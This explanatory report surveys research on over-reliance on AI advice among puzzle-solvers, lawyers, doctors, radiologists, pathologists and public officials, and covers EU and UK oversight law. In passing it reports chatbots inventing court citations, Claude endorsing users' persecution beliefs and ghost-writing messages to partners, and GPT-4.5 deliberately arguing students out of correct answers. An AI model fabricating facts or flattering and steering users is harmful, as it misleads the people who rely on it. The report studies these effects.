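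### Did the participants have reason to expect errors?

Participants in the first two experiments got no feedback on their answers and could not see the instructions that made the chatbot fail. Their experience of chatbots is unlikely to have led them to expect one to get half of a set of short puzzles wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the classic errors on standard tests of this kind, and cites earlier work in which GPT-4 scored over 90%.

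The most recent results mostly agree. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave models similar puzzles to answer in the role of particular people. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tempting wrong answer once in 2,400 responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 5 gave it a third of the time on one test, but half of the people it simulated got full marks. A model playing a person may also make mistakes it would avoid when asked directly.

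As in the hotel-review experiment, the researchers made the advice wrong far more often than normal. Participants may therefore have followed it at high rates because doing so is sensible with ordinary chatbots.

This objection explains why people were ready to accept the chatbot's answers, but it is a weaker defence of not checking them. A ball at 10 cents and a bat at $1.10 come to $1.20, which takes only seconds to check, so saving effort is a poor reason not to do it. The objection also applies less well to the people who received feedback, since anyone who used the chatbot throughout would have seen it fail about three times.

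The experiments by Jones and colleagues show how much that feedback matters. In the third, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer to each of the first four questions with some students and for the wrong answer to each with others. It then tried to talk every student out of a correct answer to the fifth. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, it succeeded with 67% of those it had helped and 21% of those it had misled. Among students who received no feedback, it succeeded with 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

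The students relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed its errors. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated a model as wrong more often when it had misled them four times than when it had helped them. Yet they adopted the misleading model's final answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the helpful model. The final question was the one they had felt least sure about, either among those they had answered correctly or among those they had answered wrongly.

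Students noticed some falsehoods. The first conversations in the first two experiments were about questions they felt sure about, and the model changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. They could apparently judge an argument when they knew something about the subject. But people often consult a chatbot because they lack that knowledge, and many never find out whether its advice was right.

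Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports that Shaw describes the puzzle experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a full account of everyday use. That description is fair, because the experiments show that people will accept a chatbot's mistakes on problems they could have checked, but how often this happens outside the laboratory depends on how often chatbots make such mistakes.

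### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline a question when they don't know the answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

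In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in search engines. The share of questions people declined then fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

When people were not paid for accuracy, those with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. So on about 18 questions in every 100, the AI's answer replaced a correct one that they would otherwise have given. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

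Three of the experiments also offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer neither gained nor lost them money, so people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth experiment, which reminded participants of these terms before every question, the payments had a modest effect on people with AI. They consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%.

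People with AI would still have done much better without it. They got 16% of the questions right and about 76% wrong, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI got 27% right, declined to answer 41%, and lost about half a cent per question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what participants could have known, and nobody had told them that this model fails at film details. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

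The participants didn't know which questions a language model is likely to get wrong. The model learns mainly from text, so it is likely to get a costume detail wrong if few people have written about it, but its answer looks the same as any other. The researchers have not yet tested whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

### Invented court cases

Courts keep an unusual public record of people acting on false text, because a judge or opposing lawyer can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in 2025. By late November 2026, his database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet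 the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represented themselves. Many of them can't get a lawyer, and they may not know how to look up a citation. The lawyers in the database have less excuse, since checking that a case exists is a routine part of their job.

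The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. Lawyers do not seem to be using AI less. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If models invent fewer cases, the count will fall even if nobody checks more carefully.

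The database *AI Hallucination Cases* can't show how often people over-rely on AI. According to its description, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and those that users deleted before filing. Suppose chatbots put invented citations into 1,000 draft filings and users correct half of those drafts. The courts then receive 500 bad filings, the same number as if chatbots had put invented citations into only 500 drafts and users had corrected none.

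Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But citing a made-up case is one of the easiest errors to prove. Hicks points out that AI can produce arguments that subtly harm the client, and a court has no reason to record those as fabrications.

### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The team, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, used an automated tool to analyse the conversations without exposing users' private data. The tool rated each conversation for its potential to leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values.

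Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared as a severe risk in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some of the worst cases, Claude endorsed users' elaborate beliefs that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote complete messages to romantic partners, which users appeared to send word for word. A few of those users came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

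Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team could not determine why, but the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed. If users like these answers at the time, training models on user ratings may produce more of them.

The figure of one in 1,000 mainly measures potential harm, so it is not a rate of over-reliance. A transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe or do. If a user says nothing more to the chatbot after a false answer, the transcript looks the same whether they checked the answer and discarded it or copied it into a report. The figure also includes conversations in which Claude made no mistake for the user to accept. To calculate how often people over-rely on chatbots, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and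 what users did with them, and neither the transcripts nor the court decisions contain both.

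## How does AI advice affect doctors' errors?

Experiments can record both which of the AI's answers were wrong and how doctors responded to them. In these experiments, doctors accept a good deal of wrong advice. They also reject correct advice, which does more harm as the AI gets better.

### Two radiology studies that seemed to disagree

Two studies from 2023 had opposite results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. This rating was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

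| Mammograms rated correctly | AI rating right | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

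The two columns cover different mammograms, and nobody rated them without the AI. Radiologists working alone would also have misjudged some of the 12, so the gap between the columns is larger than the harm done by the AI's wrong ratings. All three groups also misjudged about a fifth of the mammograms on which the AI was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

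The other study found that radiologists gave an AI's estimates too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a revision of their 2023 paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate how likely patients were to have various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-rays, and for some cases they also saw the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers took the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

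The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its estimates narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, and got worse when its estimate was uncertain. They also improved when they would have been unsure without the AI, and got worse when they would have been confident that the patient was healthy. Extra information cannot harm someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that best explained the pattern. They found that radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own evidence, and treated the two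 as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a faint shadow raises that to 75%, or odds of three to one. If the AI also estimates 75% because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will multiply the odds by three again, to nine to one, or 90%. Counting the AI at half strength, which means multiplying by the square root of three instead, still gives 84%. The radiologist has then given the AI less weight than separate evidence would deserve, but is still too confident because of it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone would leave doctors better off with the AI than without it. Double counting is the mistake that can make their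 decisions worse.

Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all their cases, while the most striking results from Dratsch and colleagues come only from cases where the AI was wrong. The underlying problem is that radiologists don't distinguish well between the AI's good and bad answers. For example, a radiologist who always moves a third of the way toward the AI's answer will give its good answers too little weight and its bad ones too much.

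The settings also differed. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, radiologists saw the AI give ten correct answers before the test cases. It then showed them a definite category, and they had to choose a category themselves. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists saw a probability and could adjust their own estimate slightly, which makes it easier to resist the advice in part.

### Cancers the AI does not mark

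A doctor can question a wrong rating, but when an AI overlooks a tumour, nothing appears on the screen, and the doctor may make an omission error by missing it too. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 study of such errors by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined a set of mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

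The median share of those cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. False marks had the opposite effect from the one Dratsch and colleagues had found. Of the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. On one of these mammograms, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. The AI had given its marks on that mammogram scores of 35 or lower out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

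The team also tracked readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with the AI. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, attributes the missed cancers to this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. But the two changes together reduced looking time by about 10%, while detection fell by nearly half. Many readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. Everyone also read the cases without the AI first, so the team could not rule out an effect of the order.

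Very experienced readers may be better protected against an AI's false marks than against its missed abnormalities. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. The sample was small, however, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were not protected in this way.

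### Trained doctors and expert pathologists

Training doctors in how language models fail might help them catch more of the models' mistakes. Qazi and colleagues tested doctors with such training in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional references. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

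Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 points for how often the leading diagnosis was right. These differences are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large.

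Wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had taken the course. Every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether doctors given advice that was wrong half the time did worse than they would have with no advice, or about as well.

Pathologists face a similar problem when they estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. One common kind of DNA test requires at least 25%, and a sample with fewer can give a falsely reassuring result. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors of its own on the rest.

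On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But the 25% threshold matters for treatment, and in 67 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, an expert crossed it to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 were from wrong to right.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 errors by all 560 judgments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, close to the 6–11% that a 2012 review found in other areas of medicine. In most of those judgments the error could not occur, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among the remaining cases must have been higher. But some experts would have changed their answer the second time even without an AI, and the study had no group that repeated the task alone.

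For half the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. They changed a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. The experts also moved further toward the AI's figure under time pressure. So few cases only suggest that time pressure makes these errors larger, and in a busy laboratory the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

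### Outcomes that contradict the AI

A doctor who cannot tell that a single AI answer is wrong might still learn over time that the system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

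The classification was unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients treated | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 70 | 50 |
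| Working drug, "barely sensitive" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "barely sensitive" | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The physicians had enough information to judge the drug more accurately. In the second experiment, a typical physician withheld the drug from about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients and saw about 13 of those 19 recover anyway, the same proportion as among those who got the drug. Yet physicians rated the useless drug as moderately effective for these patients. They could see every outcome, unlike the people in the mathematical model of the doctor and the biopsies, who failed to learn because some outcomes stayed hidden.

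In the first experiment, the physicians mistakenly left about 13 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated. If the patients had been real, the drug would have cured six or seven more of them.

The experiments cannot show how far AI was responsible, because every participant saw labels attributed to an AI. Labels from a human specialist might have misled them just as much. Neither the physicians' attitudes toward AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how they treated patients. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern without presenting the classification as AI-based. People also tend to credit a treatment when many patients recover, whatever the cause. The participants were people on a survey platform who said they were doctors, and because the disease was unfamiliar, they had no medical knowledge to check the label against. Vinas and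 colleagues accept that deferring to the label may have been a sensible response to that uncertainty, but point out that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug.

### Noticing that a system has failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied a system that got steadily worse. They recruited 48 people they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice that seemed to come from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also did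 not match the recording, another sign of a malfunction.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants gave the same wrong answer as the AI 42% of the time. They did better than the AI alone, but worse than they did without it.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the system" fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

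Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. This did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. Schlicker and colleagues had expected deciding first to help, since participants would have their own answer to compare with the AI's. Pesapane recommends the same habit to trainees as the easiest protection against anchoring.

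This is surprising, because people who decide first can see every disagreement with the AI. Someone who classifies 75% of recordings correctly alone would disagree with this AI about three times in the first ten recordings and seven or eight times in the last ten. One possible explanation is that participants, who had read that the AI was 96% accurate, took the growing number of disagreements as a sign of their own mistakes. Their confidence ratings for their own first answers fell as the trial went on, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers did not become measurably less accurate.

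They had some excuse for this, because nobody told them the right answers, and if the 96% figure had been true, a run of disagreements would have been much more likely to come from a tired listener than from the machine. In a clinic, a doctor would also have the patient's symptoms and other test results. The mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret too, because they may have confused people as well as warned them. But many doctors who use AI also have a published accuracy figure and little feedback. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should watch for such failures themselves, since they can compare results across thousands of patients.

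### When overruling the AI does harm

Studies that plant errors show how doctors respond to them, but not whether AI helps overall. In the Nottingham study, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If a better AI missed 10 of every 100, and readers' detection of those 10 fell by the same 32 percentage points, readers would miss about three more cancers. To make up for this, they would need to raise their detection rate for the other 90 by only about 3.6 percentage points.

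Several studies have found that doctors perform better with AI. *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI, although the share of cancers they caught and the share of healthy women they cleared did not clearly change. They also spent more time looking at areas with real lesions. Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' detection of cancer closer to that of breast specialists. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports an analysis of 43 trials, which found that doctors detect more polyps when they use AI during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.

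Gains in trials do not always appear in practice. Pesapane notes that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms, but that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

When the AI is much better than the doctor, most of the lost accuracy comes from doctors not taking its advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to work through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes how critics use such results to argue that adding a human reviewer can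 make the outcome worse if doctors dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

The gap between AI and physicians has since widened. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a study, published in *Science* that October, in which generalist physicians and the company's MAI-DxO system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

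The physicians and the system worked separately, so the study did not measure what happens when one overrules the other, but the scores limit how often overruling the system could have helped. If both figures cover the same emergency cases, the physicians alone were right in at most 20% of all cases. At that maximum, the system alone was right in 53%. So when only one of them was right, it was the system at least 73% of the time. A physician who always overruled the system when they disagreed would therefore introduce far more errors than they corrected.

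The setting was simulated, however, so there was no real patient to examine and no one was affected by the test results. In a clinic, a doctor may know things that the AI is never given. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues benefited from clinical history, which shows that such knowledge is useful.

In the heart-sound trial, participants scored lower than the AI because they overruled some of its correct answers. In the first block, the AI was right on nine of the ten recordings, but participants averaged 81%. Even if none of them caught its one mistake, they must have rejected, on average, nearly one of its nine correct answers each.

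Agarwal and colleagues reach a more radical conclusion. They calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's estimates with their own evidence properly. The choice would depend on the AI's estimate for each case. This would avoid double counting, but no doctor would check the cases that the AI handled. The heart-sound trial shows how bad the results could be if the system began to fail and nobody was monitoring it.

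### Loss of clinical skill

Doctors can check an AI's advice only as well as they can judge a case without it, and regular use may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

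Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of six percentage points, about a fifth of the earlier rate, was statistically significant.

The comparison was not randomised, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. The patients were different, and the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the later period, which may have left doctors more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they have practised for years. They may instead have been less attentive because they had got used to the AI pointing things out, and attention could recover faster than a lost skill. Whether the doctors lost skill or attention, patients examined without the AI would be worse off.

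The finding does not contradict the 43 trials in which doctors found more polyps with AI, because those trials measured what doctors find while the AI is switched on. A centre that always uses the AI could gain overall even if its doctors get worse without it, but those doctors would be less able to spot a polyp that the AI missed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors decide first may help preserve their skills, even though it did not improve their accuracy in the heart-sound trial and takes more time.

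### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors also have to consider how a decision would look in court. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that researchers presented legal scenarios to mock juries and found that a doctor who disagrees with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Bettelheim attributes this partly to a public assumption that the AI is never wrong.

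The problem is made worse because patients sue when something has gone wrong, so jurors rarely hear of a doctor who overruled an AI and was right. When the doctor was wrong, the jury sees a record of the correct warning that the doctor dismissed.

This could make it legally safer for a doctor to follow advice that they think is mistaken. For example, a doctor might be 60% sure that the AI is wrong about a patient, when wrongly following it would do as much harm as wrongly overruling it. Overruling the AI is then better for the patient. But if the doctor is twice as likely to lose a lawsuit after wrongly overruling the AI as after wrongly following it, overruling carries a relative legal risk of 0.8 (0.4 × 2), compared with 0.6 (0.6 × 1) for following it. The doctor lowers their own legal risk by doing what they believe is worse for the patient, much as doctors may do when NarxCare's scores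 discourage them from prescribing.

Mock juries show only how people might judge a doctor, so the size of this effect on actual treatment is unknown. If an AI is usually right when it disagrees with doctors, some legal pressure to take it seriously could help patients. That pressure does harm when jurors treat every disagreement that ended badly as negligence, even if the doctor had good reasons.

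Doctors' organisations are more concerned about the opposite case, where a doctor relies on wrong AI advice. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. A law that protected doctors only when they followed the AI would add to the incentive to defer. It would leave the choice to their medical judgment only if it also protected doctors who overruled the AI for good reasons and turned out to be wrong.

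## Can officials provide the oversight that the law requires?

Malpractice law deals with a doctor's decision after a patient has been harmed. For many other decisions about people, such as loans, benefits and exam marks, European law gives a human reviewer a role from the start. How well this protects people depends on whether reviewers notice when a system is wrong and then overrule it.

### What the law requires

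Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organisations may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where organisations rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

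Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by employing someone just to click "approve". The review must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to a company that made no lending decisions itself. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

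The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that borrowers would otherwise lack legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. A lender can therefore no longer take a credit score outside Article 22 just by having a clerk sign off on the decision.

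The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Counting how often clerks follow the scores would not show how carefully they check them, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can agree with a system equally often, as the invented participants Tom and Maya did.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates how AI systems are designed. Its list of high-risk uses includes marking students' work, selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system, for instance with a button. Article 26 requires the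 organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. The flight-simulator experiments suggest that awareness may achieve little, since telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference to their errors.

The Act requires more oversight of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Pairs of students in the flight task made about as many errors as students working alone, but each pair shared one job, while the Act requires two separate checks.

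The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, people affected by these decisions have to rely mainly on Article 22.

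Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone. Parliament did not define "meaningful" further but gave ministers the power to do so.

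The British rules are also more permissive. An organisation can make most significant decisions automatically without one of the EU's three exceptions, as long as it informs the people affected, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention if they want it. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. For most decisions, British law therefore relies more on a person being available when someone objects than on checks of each case.

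### Advice that confirms what people already think

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public decisions in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

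This is evidence against special deference to algorithms, but people may still have over-relied on both sources alike.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". If officials do this, they will catch a system's errors about some groups more often than about others.

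However, the pattern did not appear in the third experiment, the only one with civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The evidence that stereotypes influence how officials use algorithms is therefore weaker than the second experiment alone suggests.

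In another Dutch experiment, police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust.

It is reasonable to have more confidence in advice that matches one's own judgment. Suppose an officer is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and a system is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the system is right about 63% of the time, but an officer who accepts its advice only when it confirms their own judgment will always keep their own answer. The officer will make the same decisions as they would have without the system, although they may feel surer of them.

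Such an officer blocks the system's errors whenever their own judgment is right, which is what oversight laws are meant to achieve. But the system can never correct the officer's own errors. Selten and colleagues therefore see some promise in officers' discretion as a check on faulty recommendations, but little hope that a fair system will correct human bias.

### Judges and risk scores

Real sentencing decisions in the US state of Virginia show what happens when officials are free to ignore an algorithm. In 2002 the state's courts began scoring people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. To predict who would commit another serious crime, the score added up points for factors such as age, sex, employment and criminal record. If the score was low, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative such as probation,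 but the judge could ignore it.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the risk scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. In a 2019 version of the study, they compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff, for whom the tool recommended an alternative to jail or prison, with those just above it, who should have been almost identical otherwise. Defendants just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all defendants recommended for an alternative received one.

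The tool was supposed to reserve prison for the people most likely to reoffend. Judges shifted prison time from defendants with low scores to those with high scores, but total prison time hardly changed, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so young defendants tend to have high scores. After the courts adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations.

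The judges may have believed the score and still thought prison was wrong for a 19-year-old. A sentence reflects how much blame a person deserves as well as the risk of reoffending, and judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Their decisions count as under-reliance if the only measure is how many predictions were correct. Simulations in the 2024 version suggest that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the judges were right to depart from the scores depends on what sentences are for, and that question can't be answered by measuring the scores' accuracy.

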